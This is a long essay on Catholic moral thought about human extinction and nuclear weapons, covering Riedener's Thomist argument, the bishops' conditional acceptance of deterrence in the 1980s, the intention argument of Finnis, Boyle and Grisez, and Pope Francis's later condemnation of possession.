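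Causing human extinction would not serve God's plan. The Second Vatican Council said that the expectation of a new earth should make people care more about this one, and the moral law still applies as the end approaches. A general who launched his missiles to hasten the second coming would therefore be committing mass murder.

### Riedener's argument from Thomas Aquinas

The most careful attempt to explain why extinction is wrong on these premises comes from a philosopher, not a Church authority. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Riedener (2021) asked what Thomas Aquinas's thought implies about such risks. The final version, *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective* (2022), appeared in a collection on religion and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how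 to do the most good. His main argument covers only cases in which humanity dies out through its own actions and no other intelligence replaces it. He also treated humanity as a single agent that can have duties of its own.

He first set out an argument that he did not want to rely on. If humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a century, there will be ten million successive populations of ten billion, or 100 million billion people. Raising the chance of such a future by a millionth of a percentage point, which is one in a hundred million, is worth a billion lives on average. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, almost nothing else could matter as much.

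Riedener reached a similar practical conclusion by three other routes. One starts from natural law. Aquinas held that people can learn part of God's plan from three kinds of inclination God gave them: to stay alive, to have and raise children, and to know the truth about God. The duty to have children falls on humanity as a whole rather than on each person, so monks and nuns do no wrong by remaining celibate. But humanity as a whole has no such exemption, and if it caused its own extinction, it would fail in every part of its purpose at once, and permanently.

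Another argument concerns pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest of sins and defined as wanting an excellence beyond one's proper measure. Decisions about life and death belong to God. Most ways humanity could destroy itself involve a technology that people wrongly believe they can control. In Riedener's view, these people would have overrated their abilities and so made a decision about life and death for the whole species.

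In Aquinas's scheme, humans are the only bodily creatures made in God's image, because only they can know the truth about him. A world of flourishing societies therefore differs in kind from a world containing one lizard enjoying the sun, whereas for a standard utilitarian the two differ only in degree. On Aquinas's view, human extinction would remove a whole type of goodness from the physical universe, whose perfection depends on having many types.

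Riedener expected two moral objections. The first is that double effect excuses extinction because nobody intends it. He answered that double effect also requires proportion and necessity, and that Aquinas blamed people who kill by accident because they did not take "due care". A professor who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time does not intend to kill anyone, but is still at fault. The second objection is that charity begins with the wounded man at the roadside, not with the distant future. Riedener replied that avoiding extinction falls under the duty not to kill rather than under charity, and that killing someone in a thousand years is as wrong as killing someone next month. He called avoiding extinction "a perfect duty", which people cannot discharge by being generous elsewhere.

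So he agreed with effective altruists that preventing extinction is extremely important, but he did not base this on the number of people who could exist in the future. He doubted that Christian love includes a duty to create them, since he thought it was more about "making people happy than about making happy people". He also set different limits on what may be done to prevent extinction. A utilitarian should presumably murder an innocent scientist if that would lower the risk, but a Thomist is not permitted to.

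The argument from human value is the strongest of the three, and it does not depend on how many people the future would hold. The argument from pride is weaker. Aquinas wrote about killing, and Riedener himself added, with an "I take it", that preventing people from existing also usurps God's authority. He then described the result as the prevention of lives "perhaps by the million billions", which brings back the counting he had set out to avoid. Also, not every accident shows pride, since a careful society might take every reasonable precaution and still be unlucky.

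Riedener's claim about perfect duty also needs more work. Every advanced biology laboratory probably adds a tiny risk to humanity. If the duty were as strict as the duty not to murder, all of them would have to close. Riedener avoided this by appealing to proportion and expected harm, so a Thomist needs estimates of probability almost as much as a utilitarian does. The duty also falls most clearly on those who create a danger, such as governments with missiles. Riedener suggested that Christians have strong reasons to donate to risk research instead of disaster relief, but it is harder to see why this applies to a nurse who has never been near a weapon. Francis warned in *Laudato Si'* that today's poor "cannot keep on waiting".

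Riedener left two large questions open. The first is what follows from the belief that the dead live on, since on that belief the human race cannot, in one sense, die out. The second is whether humanity would fail or fulfil its purpose if it turned itself into a non-human AI. An AI that could know the truth about God might preserve what Aquinas valued most, but it would not continue the species, as his natural law argument requires.

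### Objections and later work

Some Catholics distrust the emphasis on survival. *Christianity's vocation in the nuclear age* argues that, as creatures, "we do not have an absolute right to exist", and that Christians must, if necessary, give up their lives for some values. In its view, biological survival is the highest value only in a crude evolutionary ethics.

That is sound Catholic teaching about individuals, but it applies poorly to the species. A martyr can give up her own life but not the lives of other people's infants, and nobody has the standing to offer humanity's existence on everyone's behalf. Martyrs also die expecting others to go on believing after them. The objection does establish the narrower point that survival cannot justify every means of securing it.

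There is still little Catholic writing on extinction as a subject of its own. *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk*, by a priest studying for a doctorate at Durham University, draws on scripture and early Christian writers to describe protecting humanity's future as cooperation with God. He hopes that a Christian imagination can help people feel connected to their descendants, and so make them more willing to make the sacrifices needed for safety. This addresses a weakness that Riedener's paper shares with most philosophy, since few people make sacrifices for the sake of the universe's perfection. Some secular historians doubt that the project can succeed, because they think people could take extinction seriously only once they had stopped believing in providence. But John Paul II seems to have taken extinction seriously while still believing in providence.

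### A war that kills 99 per cent, and a war that kills everyone

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills them all. He thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because only the second would destroy the entire human future. Most readers would probably say it was between peace and the first war.

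A war that killed 99 per cent of people today would leave about 83 million alive, roughly the population of Germany and perhaps as many as lived in the whole world three thousand years ago. If extinction is wrong only because it kills the innocent, a war that killed everyone would be about one per cent worse. The difference is greater if humanity holds creation in trust, because 83 million people could still look after what was left. If humanity has a task, the two wars differ in kind, because only the first leaves survivors who could resume it.

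No pope or council has ruled on how a nuclear war that kills everyone compares morally with one that leaves survivors. The Second Vatican Council's condemnation of destroying entire cities applies equally to both. Francis mentioned both outcomes in 2022 without weighing them against each other. Imagining the day after a nuclear war, he said that we would have to start again from scratch, "if there will still be days and human beings".

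In Genesis, the Flood kills far more than 99 per cent of people but spares Noah's family of eight. God then repeats to them the blessing he gave at the creation, telling them to be fruitful and fill the earth. If they had died too, human history would have ended. Together with Riedener's arguments, this gives a Catholic good grounds for thinking that extinction is a different kind of loss from even near-total death, though no authority has stated this as doctrine.

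Believing that the continuation of humanity matters in itself would change some decisions. Suppose a government could pay for a shelter that would keep 10,000 people alive through any war. The money would save more lives if spent on hospitals, but the shelter may still be worth building, as Noah's ark was, because it would allow humanity to continue.

In Catholic teaching, the threat of human extinction would not change what a government may do to other people. Suppose a lethal virus has escaped in a city of a million, and officials are convinced it will kill everyone on earth unless they destroy the city with a nuclear bomb that night. On Parfit's reckoning, the case for bombing the city is overwhelming. But the Second Vatican Council made no exception for saving the species when it condemned such attacks, and the American bishops wrote that Catholics must be resolved not to do moral evil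 "even to save our own lives". The officials could seal off the city and look for a treatment, even if they expected both to fail.

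## Nuclear deterrence accepted on conditions

In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned the destruction of whole cities, which the United States and the Soviet Union were threatening in order to deter each other. The council did not say whether the threat was also wrong. It criticised the arms race, "whatever one may think of this form of deterrent". In 1982 John Paul II accepted deterrence on conditions, and the bishops of several countries then had to work out what those conditions meant.

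The National Conference of Catholic Bishops began its reasoning with two dangers. A government that keeps nuclear weapons may end up fighting a nuclear war, but if it gives them up while its rival keeps them, it may lose its independence and leave weaker countries exposed. The bishops thought a balance of forces could guard against both dangers for a time. This explains why a bishop might hesitate to condemn deterrence, but it does not show that threatening a massacre to prevent one is morally permissible.

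### John Paul II's sentence of June 1982

Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's secretary of state, read the pope's message to a special session of the UN General Assembly on 11 June 1982. *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* (1982) permits deterrence in one sentence in §8, and almost every phrase in that sentence limits the permission.

The opening words, "In current conditions", limit the judgement to the circumstances of the time, so it could change if they did. Two armed blocs then faced each other, and the pope noted that the world authority John XXIII had hoped for did not exist.

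The word "deterrence" is in quotation marks. Earlier in the message John Paul called it a modern label for the Roman maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. Winters (1984) pointed out in *After Tension, Detente*, a survey of European bishops' statements, that the sentence does not specify nuclear deterrence and could mean deterrence by conventional forces alone. That is true of the sentence by itself, but the message also discusses the "balance of terror", so it is hard to believe the pope was leaving nuclear weapons out.

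John Paul II approved only deterrence "based on balance". He also quoted Paul VI's warning that each side, afraid of falling behind, tries to secure a margin of superiority. Suppose two governments have 1,000 missiles each, but each suspects the other of having 1,200. If both build 200 more to keep the balance, they add 400 missiles in total without making either country safer.

John Paul accepted deterrence "not as an end in itself" but as "a step on the way" to progressive disarmament. Threatening an enemy does not itself remove any missiles, so he seems to have meant that deterrence could hold off a war while governments negotiated. In the next paragraph he called negotiation the only realistic response to the threat of war, and asked for reductions that were balanced, simultaneous and internationally controlled.

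On those terms deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable". "May" permits deterrence without requiring it, and "still" suggests the permission is temporary. The next sentence calls it a "minimum" that nobody should be satisfied with, because of "the real danger of explosion".

The pope did not say which targets a government may threaten, or whether it may sincerely intend to carry out the threat, leaving the hardest questions to the bishops. Winters doubted that the omission was accidental.

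### How the American bishops wrote their letter

The American bishops had started work in November 1980. Their drafting committee, under Archbishop Joseph Bernardin, included Thomas Gumbleton, who led the Catholic peace group Pax Christi USA, and John O'Connor, a former chief of navy chaplains. Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale, was its principal consultant. The committee heard from people who had run American nuclear strategy and people who had devoted their lives to protesting it.

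The first draft went out in June 1982, the month of the pope's message. The bishops debated the second draft in November. Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* (1982) reported that several of them thought this draft moved too far from just-war theory toward pacifism.

On 18 and 19 January 1983 the Americans met European bishops and Vatican officials in Rome. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, the head of the pope's doctrinal office and later Pope Benedict XVI, presided. A memorandum by Jan Schotte, the Vatican official who summarised the discussion, records Ratzinger's view that a national bishops' conference has no mandate of its own to teach. It also records a request that the Americans separate binding principles from their own applications of them, which the final letter does in its opening pages. Some Europeans also had a practical worry, because the American draft rejected NATO's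 plan to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe.

The Vatican therefore influenced the letter but did not write it. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops adopted the final text on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9.

### First use and limited nuclear war

The bishops continued to reject first use, and they accepted that NATO would need stronger conventional defences if it could not answer a Soviet tank army with nuclear weapons. They called developing those defences a serious moral obligation. They asked NATO to move "rapidly" to a policy of no first use but admitted that this would take time. Although they wanted to remove the danger that a large conventional war might turn nuclear by accident or miscalculation, they wrote that this danger would help deter a Soviet invasion until the policy changed.

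The bishops asked whether leaders in a limited nuclear war would know what was happening once missiles had landed, whether commanders could keep to their chosen targets amid the destruction, what would prevent a computer error, and whether the dead would still number in the millions. They put the burden of proof on those who thought such a war could stay limited. In a footnote they quoted Harold Brown, who had written as Secretary of Defense in 1978 that the odds were high that "control would be lost on both sides".

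Even so, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops did not condemn every possible use. It expressed "profound skepticism" that any could be moral, which barely left open the possibility of a small nuclear response to a nuclear attack. *75 U.S. Catholic Bishops*, a statement issued fifteen years later, described the letter as having said that the use of these weapons would not be morally justified, which is firmer than the original. The possibility of a moral use mattered in 1983 because a government that could never rightly fire its weapons would have trouble explaining what it was threatening to do.

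### The American conditions

In the letter, the bishops give deterrence "strictly conditioned moral acceptance." They hold first that no government may intend to kill innocent people as part of a deterrent strategy, and in §188 they add three criteria.

1. Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Plans to fight a long nuclear war, or to "prevail" in one, are unacceptable.
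2. A government may have enough weapons to deter an attack and no more. It may not seek superiority.
3. Deterrence must serve as a step toward disarmament. The bishops would judge every new weapon or change of strategy by whether it made disarmament more or less likely.

The word "prevail" was topical because newspapers had reported in 1982 on secret Pentagon guidance that American forces should be able to prevail in a prolonged nuclear war.

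The second criterion is harder to apply, because someone has to say how much is enough. France had 80 single-warhead missiles on its submarines, 18 on land and 34 strategic bombers, and thought this would deter the Soviet Union. The United States had about 10,000 long-range warheads. An American official could reply that his country also protected its allies and that its forces had to survive a surprise attack. This might justify several times as many weapons as France had, but a hundred times as many is difficult to defend.

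The bishops then applied the criteria to particular weapons. They opposed any that could quickly destroy the other side's missiles but were themselves easy to destroy, and noted that several experts considered the new MX missile such a weapon. An MX carried ten warheads. If it sat in an ordinary silo, an attacker could expect to destroy all ten with two of its own, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to fire first.

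They also asked for a verified halt to new nuclear weapons, deep cuts to nuclear arsenals, a complete test ban and better protection against unauthorised launches. They wanted nuclear weapons moved away from places that an advancing army might overrun, where commanders would have to choose quickly between using them and losing them.

### The French and German letters

The German bishops published their letter in April 1983, and the French bishops published theirs in November. Reuter, in *Konfession und Ethik in der Friedensverantwortung der Kirchen*, connects the German and American letters with the debate over NATO's December 1979 decision to station new American missiles in Western Europe and offer the Soviet Union talks about removing them.

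The French bishops supported deterrence most openly, by 93 votes to 2, according to TIME's *Shared Resolve*. CESEDEN's *Ganar la Paz* (1984), a Spanish translation of their letter, shows how much they feared blackmail. They warned that a country that turns itself into a lamb may provoke the wolf, and recalled that Hitler had taken Austria and Czechoslovakia by threats because the democracies kept backing down.

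The French bishops were also unusually frank about their country's weapons. France had too few to target selectively, so it aimed them at cities, and the bishops admitted that the Second Vatican Council had condemned such attacks. But they argued that "threat is not use", and that a country forced to choose between surrender and a counter-threat could choose the lesser evil without pretending that it was good. They set four conditions for deterrence: the country must use it purely for defense, have no more weapons than it needs to make attacking it irrational, take every precaution against an error, a madman or a terrorist, and pursue a constructive policy for peace.

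The French letter quotes John Paul II's sentence in support, although French strategy did not fit it very well. The pope had approved deterrence based on balance, whereas French strategists described theirs as deterrence of the strong by the weak.

West Germany would probably have been the battlefield in a nuclear war between the blocs. Langendoerfer (1983), in *Die Friedenskraft der Kirche verstärken*, suggested that this was why the German bishops wrote less than the American bishops about how such a war might be fought. The German bishops accepted deterrence as an interim solution, provided that the weapons did not make war more likely, were no more numerous than necessary, and were compatible with arms control.

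Langendoerfer considered these the same as the American criteria. The second and third nearly are, but the first is different, because the Americans judged weapons by their purpose and the Germans by their effect. A missile built purely to deter would pass the American test, but it would fail the German one if it frightened the other side into preparing a first strike. The German test is better, since governments can always claim a good purpose.

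The German bishops were less clear about the threat itself. They called a threat of mass destruction that nobody is ever permitted to carry out "morally intolerable", but said in the same sentence that people regarded it as particularly effective in preventing war. They did not say whether its effectiveness excused it. They also declined to judge the NATO missile plan. Langendoerfer defended this, arguing that their acceptance of deterrence was hypothetical and valid only to the extent that its factual assumptions were true.

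Looking back in 2000, the German bishops wrote in *Gerechter Friede* that Catholic statements of the period had differed in nuance but had all treated nuclear deterrence as acceptable only for a limited time.

### The American review of 1988

In 1985 the American bishops appointed a committee, again under Bernardin, to check whether governments were meeting the conditions. Its June 1988 report found mixed results.

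In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons, agreeing to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. But they had not agreed on a complete test ban or on cuts to their long-range forces, and the United States had deployed 50 MX missiles despite the bishops' objections. The committee judged that pressing ahead with President Reagan's planned missile defence would not meet its moral criteria. The bishops nevertheless renewed their conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence.

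That was a generous reading of the evidence. The United States had about 23,000 nuclear warheads in both 1983 and 1988, and the Soviet stockpile had grown. The treaty was a real achievement, but it covered only a small fraction of these weapons. A month before the report, John Paul II himself told the United Nations that security based on nuclear deterrence carried "a far too high risk level" (Vatican, 1988).

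### The argument from intention

Some Catholic philosophers thought the bishops were applying the wrong test, because if deterrence requires a government to intend mass murder, cutting the number of warheads does not make it acceptable.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already argued in *Mr Truman's Degree* (1956) that killing the innocent as a means to an end is always murder. The pamphlet opposed Oxford's decision to honour the president who had ordered the bombing of Hiroshima. In *War and Murder* (1961), she criticised Catholics who misused the doctrine of double effect by treating intention as a private thought that people could direct as they liked. A pilot who destroys a city to force a surrender intends the deaths, even if he tells himself that he wants only the surrender.

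John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez developed the case against deterrence in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They examined what the Western nuclear powers had said about their policies and found threats to destroy a city in return for losing one and, if all else failed, to devastate Soviet society.

1. It is always wrong to kill innocent people intentionally.
2. If an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend to do it, even on a condition that may never be met.
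3. Nuclear deterrence, as the Western powers practise it, includes a real intention to kill innocent people if the enemy attacks.
4. Therefore nuclear deterrence is wrong.
5. Since good results cannot justify a wrong of this kind, it remains wrong whatever it prevents.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez believed that deterrence was restraining a tyrannical power and that the West might fall under Soviet domination without it. They still concluded that the West must give up its deterrent at once, even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

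A Catholic cannot easily deny the first premise. The second is also well supported by ordinary cases. Suppose a man buys poison and resolves to kill his brother if their father leaves the brother the house. The father leaves it to the man instead, so nobody dies, but for a time the man was fully prepared to commit murder.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that deterrence is an exception. The man with the poison forms his intention because he wants his brother out of the way if the condition is met, whereas a government forms its intention so that the condition will never be met. Kavka thought that if a sincere threat is very likely to prevent a war that would kill millions, it could be right to intend something that would be wrong to do.

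The French bishops came close to this position when they wrote that a threat is not obviously immoral just because the threatened act would be. Winters replied that in Catholic tradition, willing an immoral act is already wrong, even if nobody ever carries it out. Kavka has shown that such an intention may have excellent effects, but the tradition Winters describes does not allow good effects to excuse a murderous intention. A Catholic who wants to defend deterrence must therefore deny the third premise, that the intention exists.

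### Three replies

Winters thought defenders of the French letter would most likely say that the threat is a bluff. He replied with a dilemma. If all the responsible French officials know that the threat is empty, the Soviet government will know too, and the threat will not deter anyone. If only the president and the prime minister know, everyone below them must sincerely prepare to destroy cities, with the Church's assurance that they may.

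Britain's arrangements illustrate the second possibility. Each prime minister writes sealed instructions telling the commanders of the missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A prime minister could order them not to retaliate, and nobody else would know. But the crews would still spend months at sea ready to fire, and the deterrent would depend on that readiness. The bluff fails because it spares one person from intending a grave wrong only by requiring hundreds of others to be willing to commit it.

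Another reply is that the weapons threaten only military forces. The American assurance that Soviet civilians were not targeted "as such" was a version of this reply. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote to Bernardin in January 1983 that the words "as such" carried "no deliberately opaque meaning". But he also refused to suggest that military targets inside cities would be safe, because the Soviet Union might then move more of them there.

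This reply has two difficulties besides the number of civilians who would die. The first is that the threat may deter because those civilians would die. If Soviet leaders would accept the loss of their missile bases but not of Moscow, then a threat that works by endangering Moscow seems to use its people as a means, even if the official target is a ministry. Paul Ramsey, an American Protestant theologian, had argued in the 1960s that a government could deter an enemy through the side effects of lawful attacks without intending them. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez answered that a government whose threat depends on these side effects has made them part of its plan.

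The other difficulty, which the National Conference of Catholic Bishops recognized, is that aiming only at military targets threatens the enemy's missiles and so makes a crisis more dangerous. The plan that best protects civilians in theory could therefore violate the bishops' other conditions. The reply works only for a limited force aimed at targets far from cities, such as fleets and remote bases, and only if the enemy would fear losing them. The American plan was very different and included sixty targets in Moscow.

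The remaining reply is that a government may keep the weapons without deciding to use them. The bishops of England and Wales raised this possibility with the Foreign Secretary in December 1982. The Dutch bishops came close to adopting it in May 1983, when they condemned all use of nuclear weapons, gave no approval to threats, and allowed possession to continue until both sides could reduce their stockpiles. Casaroli spoke similarly in San Francisco that November. He saw general agreement that states could stockpile the weapons "not in order to be used" but to prevent the other side from using theirs. Uncertainty about what the owner would do might be enough to deter the enemy.

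This is the strongest of the three, but it needs to be stricter. A man who keeps a loaded gun and says he has not yet decided whether to shoot his neighbour's children is hardly innocent. So the government would have to decide never to attack cities, but keep that decision secret. It also could not ask anyone else to prepare such an attack, which rules out war plans against cities and crews trained to carry them out. It might store its warheads apart from its missiles, as a reserve whose existence alone would make an enemy cautious.

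A posture like that could escape the argument from intention, but no Western nuclear power had one in 1983. Their missiles were on alert, with targets assigned. The American bishops asked early in their letter, "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" but never answered directly. They had been stricter in 1979, when, according to Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, they were willing to tolerate possession during negotiations but called the declared intent to use strategic nuclear weapons wrong.

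The 1983 letter forbids only the intention to kill the innocent, and it accepted the government's assurances as meeting that requirement "in principle at least". Its acceptance of deterrence therefore depends on a disputed claim about what American officials intended. If Finnis, Boyle and Grisez were right about those intentions, the 1983 deterrent violated the letter's own moral limit, regardless of progress on disarmament.

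### Conditional acceptance as a general form

Similar reasoning can apply to practices other than deterrence. Suppose a city has an old power station that harms people's lungs. Closing it today would leave homes without heat in winter, so the council lets it run while a replacement is being built. The old station may supply only heating, at no more than the necessary output, and the council inspects progress on the new plant every year. Some people give a similar justification for racing to build advanced AI in order to keep it safe.

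The general form has five parts:

- The practice is dangerous but not wrong in itself.
- Stopping it immediately would probably cause something worse.
- It has one stated purpose, and people carry it on only as far as that purpose requires.
- It is temporary, and those responsible are working to end it.
- Someone checks their progress, and the permission lapses if they fail.

The first part corresponds to the argument from intention. A time limit can make a risk reasonable, because a short exposure is safer than a long one, but it cannot make murder acceptable. People may sometimes have to tolerate a wrong that others commit, but they can stop their own, so a government cannot excuse its murderous intention by promising to give it up in ten years.

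A practice can fail the tests in three main ways. Its purpose can expand, as when the owners of the power station begin selling electricity abroad, or a government that built missiles to prevent a nuclear war starts planning to win one. The practice can grow beyond what its purpose needs. Or the work of ending it can stall, which is the hardest failure to prove because those responsible can always say they need more time.

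The Pershing II missile shows how much the verdict can depend on when someone checks. The bishops noted in 1983 that several experts considered it useful mainly for a first strike, and when the first ones reached West Germany that November, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on such weapons. Anyone applying the third American criterion in 1984 would have said the missile had set disarmament back. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy every Pershing II along with the Soviet missiles it was meant to counter. Supporters of the deployment claimed it had forced the Soviet Union to negotiate, while others gave more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985.

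If a government may count every new weapon as a future bargaining chip, it can never fail the test of progress. A usable test needs a deadline for the promised reduction, and the American letter did not set one. The bishops could review the government's record but could not enforce their conditions, so the most they could do was withdraw their approval.

In 1979, Cardinal John Krol of Philadelphia, speaking for the American bishops, told the Senate that if hope of negotiated disarmament disappeared, the Church would "almost certainly have to shift" to an uncompromising condemnation of both the use and possession of nuclear weapons. Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric* criticized the second draft of the bishops' 1983 letter for dropping "almost", which made the warning absolute. The final letter quotes a different part of his testimony and leaves the warning out.

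## The condemnation of possessing nuclear weapons

In 1979, Cardinal Krol warned that the Church might come to condemn the possession of nuclear weapons. Pope Francis did so in 2017, when he said in a speech at the Vatican that having them is wrong, as well as using them.

Francis did not explain why something John Paul II had called morally acceptable no longer was. The world might have changed, governments might have failed to meet the conditions, or the Church might have decided that its earlier principle was mistaken. The reason matters to a government that wants to keep its weapons, because it could hope for better circumstances or start meeting the conditions, but it could not keep them under a principle that forbids possession outright.

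### From Benedict XVI to the Vienna paper

Vatican diplomats spoke bluntly against nuclear weapons before the popes did. In 1997 Archbishop Renato Martino, the Holy See's observer at the United Nations, told a UN committee that nuclear weapons could not be justified and deserved condemnation. The Holy See's UN mission has since explained that the Vatican never accepted deterrence as permanent, and pressed harder for abolition as the "central promise" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty went unfulfilled. Under that treaty, signed in 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, while the other parties promised never to acquire any.

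In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2006, *In Truth, Peace*, Benedict XVI (2005) criticised governments that count on nuclear arms for their security. He called their view "not only baneful but also completely fallacious", because a nuclear war would have no victors. He wanted all states that had nuclear weapons, openly or secretly, or planned to get them to work for "progressive and concerted" disarmament and spend the savings on development.

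Benedict attacked a belief about security, so a government could accept everything he wrote and still keep its missiles until the other nuclear powers agreed to give up theirs.

The Holy See went further in December 2014, at a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. It issued three documents there, listed in *The Holy See on the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (Auza, 2015). One was a short message from the pope, *Message of His Holiness Pope Francis* (2014), which called for a global ethic to reduce the nuclear threat. Another was a speech by the Holy See's representative in Geneva, *Statement by the Holy See at the Vienna Conference* (Tomasi, 2014), in which he asked why some states could be secure only with a particular type of weapon when all others had to manage without it.

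The third, *Nuclear Weapons: Time for Abolition*, is the most important because it gives two separate reasons for abandoning the old position. The first is that John Paul II had accepted deterrence only as a step toward disarmament, and "this condition has not been fulfilled". The second is that possessing nuclear weapons already involves preparing to use them, which undermines the distinction between possession and use that Catholic writers had long relied on. The people who run a nuclear force make targeting plans, conduct drills, alerts and readiness checks, and even screen operators for conscientious objectors.

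That comes close to the argument of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, though it starts from what crews do every day instead of what governments have threatened. But the Holy See did not go as far as their conclusion. It allowed that one might say, "by way of a narrow casuistry", that possession is not evil in itself, and added only that possession comes very close to being so. A page earlier in the same paper, it had called for people to affirm that possession is immoral.

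It is debatable whether the condition had failed. *From Deterrence to Abolition; Vatican Revises Stance on Weapons*, in the magazine America, quotes a Vatican official as saying that the nuclear powers had not met it, "at least not fully", and notes that American and Russian negotiators had greatly reduced the stockpiles. The American bishops had renewed their acceptance in 1988, when their country's stockpile had hardly changed, but the Holy See declared the condition unmet after the United States had cut that stockpile by 80 per cent, to about 4,700 warheads.

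The paper answers that disarmament had slowed and that governments were spending heavily to modernise the weapons that remained. This is a fair reply, because removing surplus warheads makes an arsenal cheaper and easier to manage, but is a step toward abolition only if the government intends to make further cuts.

### The treaty and the speech of 2017

On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to make, test, possess, use or threaten to use such weapons. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Signing and ratification by the Holy See* (2017), Archbishop Paul Gallagher signed the treaty and handed over the Holy See's ratification at a ceremony in New York on 20 September. Only Guyana and Thailand also ratified it that day. A week later, Auza said in *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Bernardito Auza* (2017) that the Holy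 See had joined because the treaty gives hope of a world free of nuclear weapons. The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons lists the Holy See among the fifty original parties on its page *Holy See*.

The Holy See ratified the treaty seven weeks before Francis himself condemned possession. It had no nuclear weapons to give up, but it had now promised in law never to possess them and was urging every other state to do the same.

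Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons on 10 November 2017, at a Vatican symposium attended by eleven Nobel Peace Prize winners, according to *America* magazine. North Korea had tested its most powerful bomb that September, and Cardinal Peter Turkson, whose department hosted the meeting, spoke of an "increasing drumbeat" of possible nuclear war. *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium* (2017) begins with the arms race and its cost, which Francis said pushes the fight against poverty into second place. He then described the catastrophic effects of any nuclear attack and said that, if one also considers the risk of an accidental detonation, the threat to use the weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned".

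Reporters differed over how much Francis had changed Church teaching. *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons* (Davenport, 2017) called the speech his first firm condemnation of possession and an extension of the Church's position. Arocho Esteves, in *Peace, dialogue held hostage by nuclear weapons threat, pope says*, wrote more cautiously that Francis "seemed to indicate" that deterrence was no longer acceptable. Some caution was justified, because the speech does not use the word "deterrence" or mention John Paul II's judgement. But deterrence requires both possessing nuclear weapons and threatening to use them, and the speech condemns both.

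### Japan and *Fratelli Tutti*

Francis visited Nagasaki and Hiroshima on 24 November 2019. In his Nagasaki speech, *Address of the Holy Father on Nuclear Weapons* (2019), he said that possessing nuclear weapons does not answer the human desire for security, and asked for support for the prohibition treaty. That evening in Hiroshima, he was blunter in *Meeting for Peace* (2019), calling the use of atomic energy for war immoral, "just as the possessing of nuclear weapons is immoral", and warning, "We will be judged on this." According to AsiaNews' *Pope in Japan* (2019), he added the words about possession to his prepared text.

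Two days later, on the flight home, he told reporters that this must go into the Catechism (*Press Conference on the Return Flight to Rome*, Francis, 2019). The Vatican's news service reported the change as settled, under the headline *not using or possessing nuclear arms will be added to the Catechism* (Vatican News, 2019). Francis had revised the Catechism on the death penalty the year before, but he died in April 2025 without making this change. The Catechism still expresses "strong moral reservations" about deterrence and does not condemn possession.

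Francis's best opportunity to put the judgement in a weightier document was his encyclical of October 2020, *Fratelli Tutti* (Francis, 2020). In §258 he wrote that it is now "very difficult" to invoke the criteria for a just war worked out in earlier centuries. In §262 he rejected deterrence as a solution to current problems and called the total elimination of nuclear weapons "a moral and humanitarian imperative". He also proposed using the money now spent on arms to set up a global fund against hunger.

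Neither paragraph says that possession is immoral. Cusimano Love writes that the encyclical holds this, but she is reading the Hiroshima speech into it. A duty to eliminate the weapons implies that they should not exist, but a government could be carrying out that duty while it still had several hundred left to dismantle. Francis had not changed his mind. AP (2020) reported that his message for the Hiroshima anniversary that August repeated that mere possession is immoral. Gallagher (2023) restated this as the Holy See's view after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had revived the fear of nuclear war.

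### Four arguments against possession

Francis combined four arguments in these speeches. They support different conclusions, and a reader could accept one while rejecting the rest.

The catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons are mainly an argument against using them. *Fratelli Tutti* calls these effects "indiscriminate and uncontainable", which combines the Council's condemnation with Pius XII's control test. A stored warhead has no such effects, so to condemn possession as well, Francis needed something like the Vienna paper's point that a force on alert is already organised for use. With that premise, the argument applies to the American, Russian, British and French forces, which all have crews ready to fire. It does not rule out possession as such, because a state could keep a few warheads in storage without crews or targets.

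The risk of accident does not depend on anyone's intentions, since a radar can give a false alarm whatever the owner of the missiles intends, but it accumulates over time. If an arsenal carries a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year, the total risk is about one per cent over ten years of serious negotiation and nearly ten per cent over a century. A government might be able to justify the smaller risk but not the larger one. Taking missiles off alert can also lower the yearly risk, so this argument condemns possession only under present conditions.

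A conversation on the flight from Japan suggests that Francis objected to nuclear weapons for more than the risk of accidents. When a journalist asked him about nuclear power stations, he said that he personally would not use nuclear energy "until its use is completely safe". He set weapons aside in the same answer "because they are destructive". Complete safety from accidents would apparently have made reactors acceptable to him, but not weapons.

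The argument from fear comes closest to condemning possession in itself. Francis said in Nagasaki that a false sense of security, sustained by fear and mistrust, ends up "poisoning relationships between peoples". Deterrents work by causing fear, so if this kind of fear is wrong, every working deterrent is wrong. But how much fear the weapons cause depends on politics, and few people in Britain worry about France's nuclear-armed submarines. Ordinary armies also deter by fear, and Francis told the reporters on the plane that armed self-defence always remains legitimate as a last resort. He presumably meant that a threat of annihilation damages trust in a way that ordinary armies do not. Even then, the argument applies only to weapons kept in order to deter, not to those awaiting dismantlement.

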